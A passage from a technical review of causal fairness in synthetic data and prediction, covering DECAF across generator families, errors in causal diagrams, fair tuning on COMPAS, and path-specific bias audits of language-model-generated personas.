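van Breugel and colleagues suggested that the technique would work with other generators but did not test this. In September 2026, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, applied DECAF's three definitions to ten generators from four families:

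- Marginals-based generators measure how often pairs of values occur together and produce records that match those counts.
- Causal GANs include DECAF itself and three variants.
- Causal diffusion models learn to turn random noise into data, one column at a time.
- Causal TabPFN predicts each column with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables.

Marginals-based generators connect columns without arrows, so Golob and colleagues stopped these generators from measuring any pair that would complete a forbidden route. For the other families, they drew one causal diagram per dataset by hand. Their demographic parity cut breaks every directed route from the protected attribute to the outcome, and their conditional cut spares routes through variables considered acceptable. (How well the acceptable influence survives is a separate question.)

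They used the Adult and COMPAS datasets, with three choices of protected and acceptable variables for each, and five random seeds. Six generators provide differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the published data, and they ran these at three privacy levels. With three cuts and an uncut comparison, there were 2,640 runs in total. For each test, they trained a classifier on the synthetic data and measured the gap between groups in its predictions for real people.

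| Dataset and family | Gap, no cut | Gap, direct arrow cut | Gap, conditional cut | Gap, all directed routes cut | AUC, no cut | AUC, all directed routes cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, marginals | 0.210 | 0.192 | 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.794 | 0.640 |
| Adult, GAN | 0.164 | 0.144 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.770 | 0.535 |
| Adult, diffusion | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.805 | 0.493 |
| Adult, TabPFN | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.081 | 0.056 | 0.846 | 0.489 |
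| COMPAS, marginals | 0.234 | 0.192 | 0.178 | 0.168 | 0.662 | 0.626 |
| COMPAS, GAN | 0.254 | 0.216 | 0.219 | 0.160 | 0.653 | 0.554 |
| COMPAS, diffusion | 0.218 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.137 | 0.647 | 0.515 |
| COMPAS, TabPFN | 0.338 | 0.226 | 0.225 | 0.104 | 0.693 | 0.536 |

The private generators in the table ran at the middle privacy level, and the figures exclude runs whose uncut data were too poor to train a useful classifier.

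Cutting all the directed routes shrank the gap in every family on both datasets, so the technique does not depend on DECAF's architecture. Cutting only the direct arrow made little or no difference on Adult, where none of the four changes was clearly distinguishable from zero. But in DECAF's own experiment, the same cut reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.054. The two studies used different diagrams, and Golob and colleagues reported the worst gap when there were several protected attributes, so the results are not directly comparable. Even so, the newer study gives much less reason to rely on the direct cut.

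The larger cuts look less impressive next to the AUC columns, because most of the classifiers were close to guessing after the full cut, and a classifier that guesses at random treats all groups alike. In a larger study of 11 datasets, Golob and colleagues tested how much this mattered by leaving the arrows uncut and scrambling the outcomes in the synthetic data until the classifier's AUC fell as much as it had under the cut. With TabPFN, this noise alone narrowed the gap 98% as much as the full cut did, and 82% as much as the conditional cut did. With diffusion, the figures were 96% and 75%. The full cut therefore narrowed the gap little more than an equal loss of accuracy would have, and the conditional cut did only somewhat better.

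For each arrow or pair removed, the conditional cut lowered AUC about 2.5 times as much in the GAN and diffusion generators as in the marginals-based ones. Golob and colleagues' explanation is that a marginals-based generator never learns the forbidden connection, whereas the others learn it first and then have to generate values from combinations of parents that did not appear in training.

Stricter privacy did not make the cuts less effective. After the conditional cut, the average gap was between 0.09 and 0.13 at all three privacy levels. However, one private GAN failed in 168 of 360 runs, giving every person the same outcome.

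Golob and colleagues also compared the cuts with eight methods that act after the data have been generated. On Adult, the full cut in a marginals-based generator left a gap of 0.006, against 0.015 for the best alternative that adjusts a trained classifier's predictions. On COMPAS, that alternative left a much smaller gap than the full cut, 0.023 against 0.148. Cutting has the advantage of being built into the published data, whereas the other methods depend on whoever trains the model choosing to use them.

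### When the diagram is wrong

All these methods use the diagram to decide what to recompute or cut, but not every mistake in it matters. Suppose the employer has complete records of experience and interview scores, corrects both by preserving ranks with a baseline of A = 0, and predicts Ŷ = Ŵ + Q̂. In the hiring model, different diagrams give these results:

| Assumed diagram | Ŵ | Q̂ | Effect of A on the prediction |
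|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | W − A | Q − A | 0 |
| Unnecessary arrow from religion to interview score | W − A | Q − A | 0 |
| Arrow from experience to interview score reversed, with religion and exam results affecting both | W − A | Q − A | 0 |
| Arrow from experience to interview score missing | W − A | Q | 1 |
| Arrow from religion to interview score in place of the one from experience | W − A | Q − 1.5A | −0.5 |
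| Unnecessary arrow from religion to exam results | W − 1.5A | Q − 1.5A | −1 |

If the arrow from experience to the interview score is missing, the method does not treat the score as a descendant of A, so it leaves the score unchanged. The employer then repeats the original interview-score mistake despite following the procedure correctly.

The last row shows that recomputation also passes errors on. Exam results and religion are associated through family background, but in the wrong diagram the association is treated as an effect of religion. The method therefore subtracts too much from exam results, and the error carries over to experience and then to the interview score. Experience alone would have an effect of −0.5, as in version (e), but the effect in the prediction is twice as large.

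Fernandes Machado and colleagues tested the effect of wrong assumptions in a simulation with 500 people. Two features, unrelated within each group, were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in group 0 and between 1 and 2 in group 1. For a person in group 0 with 0.5 on both features, the model's score was 62.2%. Changing only the group raised the score to 81.8%, and sequential transport with the correct diagram raised it to 92.5%. Adding a false arrow between the features, in either direction, hardly changed the counterfactual values.

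This result shows only that the method tolerates a mild mistake. The false arrow makes the method compare people with similar values of the other feature, but that feature carries no information within a group, so the comparison makes no difference. The unnecessary arrow from religion to interview score in the table is the same kind of error.

Another of their simulations shows that the counterfactual score can change if an arrow between two related features points the wrong way. A person in group 0 had a score of 18.24%. The counterfactual score was 61.40% if the first feature affected the second, and 56.34% if the second affected the first. Reversing an arrow makes no difference in the hiring model because all the relationships are linear and the same at every level of religion. It can change the score when the features' correlations or spreads differ between groups.

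DECAF can tolerate some wrong arrows because its three main definitions depend on associations, not on causal directions. For example, the demographic parity cut treats exam results the same way whether religion affects them or family background affects both religion and exam results. A missing association is more serious. If the diagram wrongly showed the interview score as unrelated to religion, DECAF would cut the arrow from experience to performance but keep the one from the interview score. A model trained on the synthetic data would then predict from the interview score, and religion would have an effect of 1 on its predictions for real applicants.

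van Breugel and colleagues tested DECAF on the credit data with randomly deleted, added and reversed arrows. Deletions made the synthetic data less realistic, but the fairness results stayed stable. However, they did not allow added arrows to create new indirect routes from ethnicity to credit approval. The starting diagram had 40 arrows and only one indirect route that needed cutting, so random deletions would seldom have removed an arrow that mattered for fairness.

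When a designer is unsure whether one variable affects another, drawing the arrow is safe for the rank-preserving methods only if the two variables are unrelated once the other parents are held fixed. Even then, each extra parent makes the distributions harder to estimate. In DECAF, an unnecessary arrow can make a harmless variable look associated with the protected attribute, so the generator cuts that variable's link to the outcome and loses accuracy without improving fairness.

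## Removing a forbidden influence while keeping a permitted one

An employer could remove religion's influence completely by predicting the same performance for every applicant, but that would ignore exam results and experience, which the employer may be entitled to use. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) also points out that a model can discriminate through a permitted path if nothing limits how much influence that path carries.

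*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* proposes that, along each permitted path, the attribute should affect the prediction exactly as much as it affects the real outcome. The paper applies this rule to COMPAS, supposing a court permits only the part of the racial gap due to age and sex. The table breaks down the gap between non-white and white people in percentage points.

| Part of the gap | Real reoffending | COMPAS | Predictions using fairadapt |
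|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (forbidden) | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Through juvenile record, prior offences and charge (forbidden) | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| From age and sex (permitted) | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

COMPAS fails on both forbidden parts, which should be zero. On the permitted part, neither set of predictions differs significantly from real reoffending. However, as Huang and Hooker stress, failing to detect unfairness is not positive evidence of fairness.

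### Predictive parity in derivatives

These comparisons are between two groups, which is awkward for a continuous attribute such as age. Edström and colleagues therefore restate the rule with derivatives. Take a permitted path V₁ → V₂ → … → Y, and write Ṽ_k for the pipeline's counterpart of V_k, whether recorded or generated. The prediction satisfies predictive parity in derivatives along the path if

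∂E(Ṽ_k | parents = p)/∂ṽ_{k−1} = ∂E(V_k | parents = p)/∂v_{k−1}

at every step k and for all parent values p. The parents on both sides are those of the real variable. In other words, each variable in the pipeline must respond to the one before it as the real variable does on average. Recorded variables pass automatically, so only the generated ones need checking.

This criterion separates two versions of the hiring pipeline that counterfactual fairness treats alike. Real experience rises by 1 for each extra exam point when religion is held fixed. Version (a), Ŵ = Z, matches that slope, while version (b), Ŵ = 1.5Z, has a slope of 1.5.

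### When a predictor can satisfy both demands

Edström and colleagues call a predictor fair if it satisfies statistical parity in derivatives along every forbidden path and predictive parity in derivatives along every permitted one. Such a predictor does not always exist.

Suppose A affects the outcome directly, which is forbidden, and W affects it directly, which is permitted. Let m(a, w, z) be the average outcome for people with A = a, W = w and other parents z. The theorem says that a predictor satisfying both demands exists if and only if

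∂²m/∂w∂a = 0

everywhere. This mixed derivative measures how much the outcome's response to W changes with A. The theorem therefore requires that W matter equally at every level of A.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that a formula f satisfies both demands:

1. Statistical parity in derivatives means that f does not change with a, so its slope in w does not change with a either.
2. Predictive parity in derivatives means that the slope of f in w equals the slope of m in w.
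3. The slope of m in w therefore does not change with a, so the mixed derivative is zero.

To see why it is sufficient, suppose that the mixed derivative is zero:

1. The average outcome then splits into two parts, m = g(w, z) + h(a, z), with no term that combines a and w.
2. Choose any constant c and predict f = g(w, z) + h(c, z).
3. This formula does not use a, and its slope in w is the slope of g, which is also the slope of m.

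The predictor is the full formula with everyone's attribute set to c.

A fair predictor exists when, for example, Y = W − A + e. Each unit of experience adds 1 to performance whatever the person's religion, so the employer can predict Ŷ = W. Now suppose managers give experienced staff better assignments if they are devout, so that Y = W + 0.5AW + e. Each unit of experience then adds 1 + 0.5A to performance, which is 0 for someone with A = −2, 1 for A = 0 and 2 for A = 2. A formula that ignores religion must give all three people the same slope, so no fair predictor exists.

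The theorem covers one permitted input. If exam results are also permitted, A must not interact with them either, because h(a, z) could contain such an interaction.

Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2019), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, arrive at the same additive form by asking a different question, namely when a model trained on discriminatory decisions can recover the fair ones. They train a model on all the features, including A, and then average its predictions over A. They prove that this recovers the fair decisions, up to a constant, if discrimination only added a term that depends on A alone.

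### How demanding is the condition?

Edström and colleagues describe the condition as a strong assumption. It can hold on one scale and fail on another. Suppose that being young and having a prior conviction each add 1 to the log-odds of reoffending, the scale on which logistic models add up effects. Age and conviction don't interact on that scale, so the condition holds for log-odds, but it fails for probabilities. If an older person without a conviction has a 50% chance of reoffending, a conviction raises that chance by 23 points (from 50% to 73%), but it raises a young person's chance by only 15 points (from 73% to 88%).

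Data can provide some evidence of whether direct, indirect and spurious influences interact, and *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (Plečko, 2024) develops tests for this. One measure computes the direct effect of the attribute A twice, first with the intermediate variables at the values they would have under one value of A and then at the values they would have under another, and compares the results. The tests also work on log-risk and log-odds scales.

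However, interactions can cancel out in an average. In the simulation where the outcome is A × Z × W plus noise, the mixed derivative with respect to A and W is Z, which is positive for half the population, negative for the other half, and averages to zero.

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* requires only that average effects match, a weaker condition that is easier to satisfy for the same reason. It proves that a suitable predictor exists when direct, indirect and spurious influences are all permitted, and says that the construction adapts to other choices. In the example with biased managers, Ŷ = W has the right average slope because A averages 0, but it overstates the value of experience for people with A = −2 and understates it for people with A = 2.

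### Correcting an earlier variable

The designer can close an indirect forbidden path by removing any one of its links, and so can choose a link where the attribute's influence does not interact with anything permitted.

Edström and colleagues extend the theorem in this way. A predictor satisfying both demands exists if some variable on the forbidden path, other than A itself, meets either of these conditions:

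- It is not on the permitted path.
- Its average value has a zero mixed derivative in its two parents along the forbidden and permitted paths.

They only outline the proof, and unlike the main theorem, this result does not say that a predictor exists *only* if the condition holds.

Their appendix gives an example. In the notation of the hiring model, with r, s, t and k as coefficients, it is

W = rA + sZ + e4, Y = tA + kWZ + e5.

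Experience and exam results now reinforce each other. The forbidden paths are A → Y and A → W → Y, and all other paths are permitted.

Suppose the employer corrects only the final prediction. To block A → W → Y, it has to stop the prediction from responding to experience. But to keep the permitted path Z → Y, it has to let the prediction rise by kW per exam point, an amount that depends on experience. These requirements conflict because the mixed derivative of the outcome in W and Z is k.

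The link from religion to experience has no such conflict, because average experience is rA + sZ, and its mixed derivative in A and Z is zero. The employer can therefore generate experience without religion and use it in the real formula for performance, leaving out the direct contribution of religion:

Ŵ = sZ, Ŷ = kŴZ.

Religion is an input to neither formula, so both forbidden paths are closed. The permitted slopes are as follows:

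| Link | Slope in the world | Slope in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Exam results to experience | s | s |
| Experience to performance | kZ | kZ |
| Exam results to performance, with experience held fixed | kW | kŴ |

For the last link, the paper uses a coefficient β with the subscript Z,Y, which none of its equations defines. The table gives the correct derivatives. They are equal whenever real and estimated experience have the same value, as the definition requires, so the paper's conclusion still holds.

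Predictive parity in derivatives matches the equations, but the slopes can still differ for an actual applicant. Suppose all four coefficients are 1 and an applicant has A = 1, Z = 2 and W = 4. An extra exam point directly adds 4 to this person's real performance but only 2 to the prediction, because their actual experience is 4 and their estimated experience is 2.

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra had already proposed correcting a tainted variable before using it to make the final prediction. In their example, a bank removes the effect of race from an applicant's salary before setting an interest rate. If the bank knows the real salary, Grabowicz and colleagues recommend keeping the person's own residual. For the hiring applicant, this gives an experience of 4 − 1 = 3 and a prediction of 3 × 2 = 6, instead of 4. This prediction is the average performance of people with A = 0, Z = 2 and W =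 3, where 3 is the experience this applicant would have had if A were 0.

Without the residual, the method needs another variable to predict experience from. If exam results did not affect experience, the regression would use religion alone, and removing religion would leave only a constant. Adding neighbourhood would not help, because it predicts experience only as a proxy for religion.

### Fitting the earlier variable without inflating its weights

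The appendix example assumes that the employer knows s. If the employer simply leaves religion out and regresses experience on exam results, the slope is

cov(W, Z)/var(Z) = (r cov(A, Z) + s var(Z))/var(Z) = s + r cov(A, Z)/var(Z).

With the hiring model's values, this gives 1.5, as in version (b), instead of 1. The forbidden path is still closed, but the permitted path from exam results through experience is now 50% too strong.

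As before, the remedy is to include religion when fitting the model and then set it to a constant when predicting. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes a variant that averages the model's prices over a chosen distribution of the protected characteristics.

The final formula needs the same treatment, so Edström and colleagues train it on recorded experience and substitute generated experience only afterwards. If the employer instead trained it on generated experience (Ŵ = Z) and exam results, the best prediction would be 1.5Z² + 0.5Z rather than Z², because religion still influences the training outcomes.

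### Fair tuning

In practice, designers rarely know the equations. Edström and colleagues propose a method called fair tuning, which needs only a causal diagram with the forbidden and permitted paths marked. It has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary neural network, Ŷ_U, on all the outcome's parents, including the protected attributes.
2. Make a copy, Ŷ, and adjust it to minimise the loss below.

Loss = L(Ŷ, Ŷ_U) + λ_S Σ|∂Ŷ/∂x| + λ_P Σ|∂Ŷ/∂w − ∂Ŷ_U/∂w|

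Here x ranges over the forbidden inputs and w over the permitted ones. The L term keeps the copy's predictions close to the original's. The λ_S term penalises any response to forbidden inputs, and the λ_P term penalises changes in the response to permitted inputs. The designer can adjust the two weights to choose a compromise when no fair predictor exists.

The copy starts out identical to the original network, so only the λ_S term is above zero at first. The other two terms compare the copy with the original rather than with real outcomes. This comparison reduces overfitting, but the λ_P term also preserves any wrong response to a permitted input that the original has learned.

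Simulation results were consistent with the theorem. In the linear simulation, where A does not interact with the permitted inputs, increasing both weights together reduced both kinds of unfairness. When the outcome was A × Z × W plus noise, larger weights reduced the forbidden influence but did not bring the permitted influence closer to its true value. A search over 1,024 combinations of the two weights found none that brought both errors close to zero.

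To correct an indirect forbidden path, a designer would apply fair tuning to each generated variable in turn. Edström and colleagues describe this procedure but tested only corrections to direct paths.

### Results on COMPAS

Their test on real data used the COMPAS records of African-American and Caucasian people, of whom 47% reoffended within two years. The inputs were race, sex, age, number of prior offences and charge degree. They forbade the direct paths from race, sex and age to reoffending but permitted paths through prior offences and charge degree, so race could still influence the prediction through a person's criminal record. The hypothetical court in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* made the opposite choice about the same paths.

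Edström and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,000 bootstrap samples, each made by drawing people at random, with replacement, from the original dataset. They compared fair tuning with two other methods, one that penalises only forbidden influence and one that replaces each protected attribute with its average or most common value. The table gives mean results. The last two columns measure influence on the log-odds scale, and lower values are better.

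| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Forbidden influence | Error in permitted influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 69% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Fair tuning, λ_S = 10, λ_P = 10 | 66% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Fair tuning, λ_S = 10, λ_P = 1 | 65% | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Penalty on forbidden influence only | 64% | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Attributes replaced | 63% | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The unconstrained network scores 0 in the last column because it is the standard of comparison. The constrained methods have similar accuracy, so they differ mainly in how they treat permitted inputs. With equal weights, fair tuning removed 90% of the forbidden influence and kept the response to prior offences and charge degree close to the original.

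That result looks weaker when measured by a contrast, which switches the attribute from 0 to 1 and records how much the prediction changes. A contrast is the more natural check here because race and sex are binary in these data. A derivative measures only the slope at 0 or at 1, and a network can be flat at both points but rise between them. For example, 3a² − 2a³ has a slope of zero at a = 0 and a = 1, yet it increases from 0 to 1.

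| Influence of a binary input | Derivative, no constraint | Derivative, equal weights | Contrast, no constraint | Contrast, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (forbidden) | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Sex (forbidden) | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Fair tuning with equal weights removed at least 94% of each forbidden influence as measured by derivatives, but left more than a quarter of each as measured by contrasts. The error in the permitted influence of charge degree also differed, at 0.02 for derivatives and 0.11 for contrasts. Both measures were zero for race and sex when λ_P = 1 or when the penalty on forbidden influence was used alone. Edström and colleagues recommend that designers who care about contrasts put them directly into the loss.

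## Language models that generate several attributes in turn

The employer in the hiring example chose which variable to generate and wrote its formula. A large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, can generate a person's entire profile from one request, without anyone writing a formula for any part.

Okanović and colleagues give the example of an analyst who needs fictional job applicants to test an employment-support service. She takes a sex and an age from census data and asks a language model for a story about such a person that mentions their education, employment status and salary. The probability of any combination of answers is a product of three factors:

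P(education | sex, age) × P(employment | sex, age, education) × P(salary | sex, age, education, employment)

The language model supplies all three factors, each of which acts as a structural equation. An ordinary classifier that predicts salary from a census record supplies only the last one, because the record already contains the person's real education and employment. In the story, the model generates education and then uses it to generate later attributes, so a distorted education equation also distorts salary.

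### Why a model's equations differ from the world's

Language models learn from text, which is not a representative sample of people. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models reproduce US population statistics, using 169 tasks from ten datasets. One task was to give the share of people of a certain age who have ever used marijuana. A model scored 0 if it did no better than a crude guess, such as giving every answer equal probability, and 100 if its answers were statistically indistinguishable from the real data.

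When the models answered questions about one person ("Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?"), the best average score was 22 on tasks that gave one characteristic and 17 on tasks that gave two to five. Asking for the probability directly raised the best scores to 41 and 33. On a subset of the harder tasks, predicting the population average for everyone would have scored 46, so the models showed little knowledge of how people differ. Web access did not help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored 0. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

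Errors grow as a language model fills in more of a person's profile. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million fictional Americans with six open models and asked language models how these people would vote. The simplest profiles contained only age, sex, race and state, sampled from census data. In the next two tiers, a language model added measurable attributes such as income, then subjective ones such as political affiliation. In the last tier, the model wrote a free-form description.

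In a simulation of the 2024 presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, profiles built only from census data came closest to the real result. As the model supplied more of each profile, the simulated votes moved further left, until every state voted Democratic. But each tier of profiles added different kinds of attribute, so the experiment cannot show which equation caused the shift, or through which path.

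### Switching each equation between the world and the model

Plečko separates these contributions with selector nodes. A selector node is an extra variable in the causal diagram that determines whether another variable takes its equation, including its random error, from the world or from the language model. Plečko groups the variables into three blocks, each with its own selector:

- the protected attribute A and background variables Z, which are correlated with A but not affected by it
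- the mediators W, which A affects and which affect the outcome
- the outcome Y

In the hiring model, the blocks are religion and exam results, then experience, then performance. If the diagram is right, the average outcome for any mixture of equations is

Σ E(Y | a₁, w, z) × P(w | a₂, z) × P(z | a₃), summed over all w and z.

Each factor can come from the world or the model and can use a different value of the attribute. Changing only a₁ gives the direct influence, changing only a₂ the indirect influence, and changing only a₃ the spurious influence.

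Suppose a language model generates applicants as if experience were 0.5A + Z + e4 and performance were 0.3A + 0.8W + e5. Suppose also that its exam results rise by 1 per unit of religion, while real results rise by 0.5. The table shows each influence per unit of religion as the model's equations replace the real ones one block at a time.

| Equations taken from the model | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total |
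|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Performance | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Performance and experience | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| All | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The total is 1.5 in both the world and the fully generated profiles, so an audit that compared only the totals would find no change. But the generated profiles contain a direct influence that does not exist in the world, less than half of the real indirect influence, and a larger spurious influence.

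Plečko's theorem splits the change in the total in the same way, first by path and then by replaced equation, which gives nine terms. For example, the indirect influence falls by 0.6, of which 0.2 comes from the performance equation and 0.4 from the experience equation.

For an ordinary classifier, the replacements after the second row change nothing, because the mediators and background variables keep their real equations. So only one of the three terms for each path can differ from zero.

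The share of a change that the method attributes to each equation depends on the order in which the equations are replaced. If the experience equation were replaced first in the example, it would account for 0.5 of the 0.6 fall in the indirect influence, and the performance equation for only 0.1. Plečko starts with the outcome because a researcher can then copy the earlier variables from real records and have the model fill in the rest. The reverse order would require feeding invented backgrounds into the real-world equations, which the researcher would first have to estimate.

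### Ten models and three surveys

Plečko applied the method to ten models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. He left out closed models because of the cost. The real-world influences came from three 2023 US surveys. The influences are in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, and a positive number means a worse outcome for the first group named.

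| Outcome | Groups compared | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly marijuana use | Black or Hispanic and white adults | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Diabetes | Black or Hispanic and white adults | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| Salary below $50,000 | Employed women and men | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 |

The salary data include only people with jobs. Sex can affect who has a job, so the selection problem Fawkes and colleagues describe may distort these estimates.

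For each survey, the experiment had four steps:

1. Draw 8,192 people, using the survey's weights to make them representative. Every model received the same people.
2. Give the model a list of known facts about each person and a list of unknown facts with the allowed answers, and ask for a short story that mentions all of them.
3. Have a second language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read the story and choose the allowed answer that matches each unknown fact.
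4. Estimate the direct, indirect and spurious influences from the completed records.

Plečko ran this with only the outcome unknown, then with the mediators unknown too, and finally with everything unknown. To check step 3, a person read 140 randomly chosen answers in their stories. About 5% of the stories were too unclear to judge, and the person agreed with the second model on 96.4% of the rest.

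The three stages produced 27 influences per model. Plečko compared each influence with its value in the survey and counted it as amplified if it had the same sign but was larger, dampened if it had the same sign but was smaller, and reversed if it had the opposite sign. Depending on the model, 15–44% were amplified, 30–59% dampened and 7–44% reversed. Qwen 3.5 27B had the most reversals, while the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B was among the models with the fewest.

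These shares are less precise than they appear. Three of the nine survey influences are not distinguishable from zero, so a third of the labels are based on comparing a model with a survey estimate whose true sign is unknown. The paper also says the shares cover only influences that disadvantage the protected group, but the percentages correspond to fractions of all 27 influences.

Models from the same family had results no more alike than models from different families. The average distance between results was 0.80 within families and 0.76 for random groupings. With so few models, the test could easily miss a real resemblance, but it gives an auditor no reason to assume that one model's results apply to others in its family.

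### Two reversals

Plečko examined two models in detail. The table follows one influence for each of them as the model supplies more equations.

| Equations taken from the model | Gemma 3 27B: direct influence of race on marijuana use | Qwen 3.5 27B: indirect influence of race on diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| None (survey data) | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 1.3 |
| Outcome | −1.8 ± 2.7 | 3.2 ± 1.3 |
| Outcome and mediators | 4.3 ± 2.9 | −0.1 ± 1.8 |
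| All | −1.0 ± 8.3 | −6.3 ± 1.5 |

In the survey, Black and Hispanic adults were less likely to use marijuana monthly than white adults of the same sex, age, education and income. When Gemma supplied only the outcome, the difference shrank and was no longer distinguishable from zero. When Gemma also supplied education and income, the difference reversed.

New equations for education and income can change even the direct influence of race. This influence is an average over people with different educations and incomes, and in Gemma's stories the racial difference varies with both, so changing the mix of educations and incomes changes the average. This cannot happen in the hiring example, because the direct influence there is the same for everyone.

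Plečko calls Gemma's result a stereotyped belief about minorities. The evidence comes from requests that supplied race, sex and age. When Gemma generated every attribute, the interval was too wide to show a difference in either direction.

The reversal for Qwen is clearer. In the survey, differences in education, income, weight and exercise add 2.7 points to the diabetes risk of Black and Hispanic adults. Using only Qwen's outcome equation hardly changed this, but when all of its equations were used, the same path reduced their risk by 6.3 points. The direct influence also reversed, from 5.7 to −1.8 (± 1.6), mostly because of the outcome equation.

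An auditor would have missed the reversal in both columns if they had tested these models like ordinary classifiers, supplying real records and asking only for the outcome.

### Causally fair generation

Correcting the model's statistics would not be enough for the analyst with the fictional applicants, because accurate profiles would reproduce real disparities. She wants to remove the direct influence of sex on employment and salary but keep differences that arise through education, which statistical parity for salary would also erase.

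Okanović and colleagues propose a method called causally fair generation, which has five steps:

1. A language model identifies which attributes a request supplies and which it asks for.
2. The system fits a statistical model of these attributes to real population data.
3. It takes a causal diagram from a library or has a language model propose one.
4. The user chooses which influences to remove, and fairadapt, the rank-preserving program, adapts the population data accordingly.
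5. The system draws the requested values from the adapted population, and the language model writes a story around them. If a value is missing or wrong, the system asks for another story.

The language model therefore no longer supplies the equations for the listed attributes. Its remaining job is to put a finished record into words.

If the user removes every direct and indirect influence, step 4 amounts to recursive substitution, which is the earlier recomputation rule with the protected attribute set to a baseline a₀ in every equation:

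Ŷᵢ = fᵢ(a₀, Z, Ŷ₁, …, Ŷᵢ₋₁, Uᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the real-world equation and Uᵢ is the person's own error. Okanović and colleagues prove that the generated record then has the same distribution for every value of A among people with the same background:

P_adapted(y | a, z) = P_world(y | a₀, z).

The proof has three steps:

1. Every equation uses a₀, so the regenerated record is the one the person would have had if A had been a₀.
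2. The diagram assumes that A is unrelated to the errors among people with the same background. The distribution of the regenerated record is therefore the same whatever the person's actual A.
3. For people whose actual A is a₀, the regenerated record is the real one, which gives the right-hand side.

The guarantee applies within each background group, so if the women in the data are older than the men and age affects salary, a gap in average salary can remain unless the user also removes the spurious influence. Step 2 of the proof also relies on the kind of assumption that Fawkes and colleagues think is usually false for selected datasets.

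### Permitted sets

The user permits some paths by naming a set of generated attributes for each output. A path from the protected attribute is permitted if it passes through at least one attribute in the set. If the set for salary contains only education, the paths sex → education → salary and sex → education → employment → salary are permitted, but sex → salary and sex → employment → salary are not.

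Okanović and colleagues recommend that the set be backward closed, meaning that if it contains an attribute, it also contains every parent of that attribute that A affects. The set containing only education is backward closed, because education's only parents are sex and age. The set containing only employment is not, because it leaves out education, a parent of employment that sex affects.

If the analyst permits only employment, the path sex → education → employment → salary is permitted, so employment must be calculated using the person's real education. But sex → education → salary is forbidden, so salary must be calculated using the education the person would have had under the baseline sex. Both values are needed for the same person, but as in Silva's example, no data can show both.

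Adding education to the set solves the problem because every equation can then use the person's real education. However, it also permits the path sex → education → salary. An analyst who will not accept this path can keep the smaller set, but the system then assumes that people would keep their rank if their sex changed. Backward closure is therefore sufficient for the calculation, but necessary only if the analyst rejects that assumption.

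### Requests that run against causal order

A user can also supply later attributes and ask for earlier ones. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave language models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to describe a matching person, including their gender, race and politics. When they changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a scale that covers traits such as hostility and impulsiveness, the share of non-binary people in GPT-4o's profiles rose from 29% to 89%. GPT-3.5's share stayed below 1% with the same questionnaires. Both models are now old, but the difference between them shows how much the result depends on the model.

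Plečko's framework does not cover such requests. Okanović and colleagues handle them by adapting the population before conditioning on what the user supplied. In their example, the user supplies an applicant's age, degree, full-time job and salary and asks for the applicant's sex.

Suppose half of 40-year-olds are women, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women earn more than $50,000. In the real population, a 40-year-old who earns more than $50,000 has a 40% chance of being a woman. In the adapted population, with men as the baseline, 60% of both groups earn more than $50,000, so the chance is 50%, the same as if the salary were unknown.

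The general result is

P_adapted(a | z, y) = P_world(a | z).

After adaptation, the later attributes y are equally likely under every value of A, so they cancel out when Bayes' rule is used to infer A from them. Age can still affect the prediction of A if the proportion of women varies with age. The cancellation also requires removing all of A's direct and indirect influences on y. If the analyst permits paths through education, men and women in the adapted population have different educations, so an applicant's education still helps predict their sex.

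### When the user supplies an intermediate value

In many requests, the user supplies the protected attribute and some of its descendants, then asks the system to generate the rest. The system controls only the values it generates, so a supplied value can bring back the attribute's influence.

In the hiring model with the interview score, the score is Q = W + e6 and performance is Y = W + Q + e7. A user supplies A = 1, Z = 2 and the applicant's real experience, W = 4, and asks the system for the interview score and performance. On average, it generates a score of 4 and performance of 8. If A had been 0, experience would have been 3, the interview score 3 and performance 6. Setting religion to its baseline in the equations for the interview score and performance changes nothing, because those equations do not use religion. Religion still affects both values through the supplied experience,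 which it raised from 3 to 4.

Okanović and colleagues discuss two ways to avoid this. The user can enter the already adjusted value, 3, and the system continues from there. If the user enters the unadjusted value, 4, the system has to replace it with 3 before generating anything else. The system cannot determine from the number alone whether it has been adjusted, so the user has to specify this.

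Overwriting is harmless for fictional test data, but for a real applicant it would produce a profile that contradicts the application form. Okanović and colleagues analyzed this case in theory but did not include it in their experiments.

### How well the method worked

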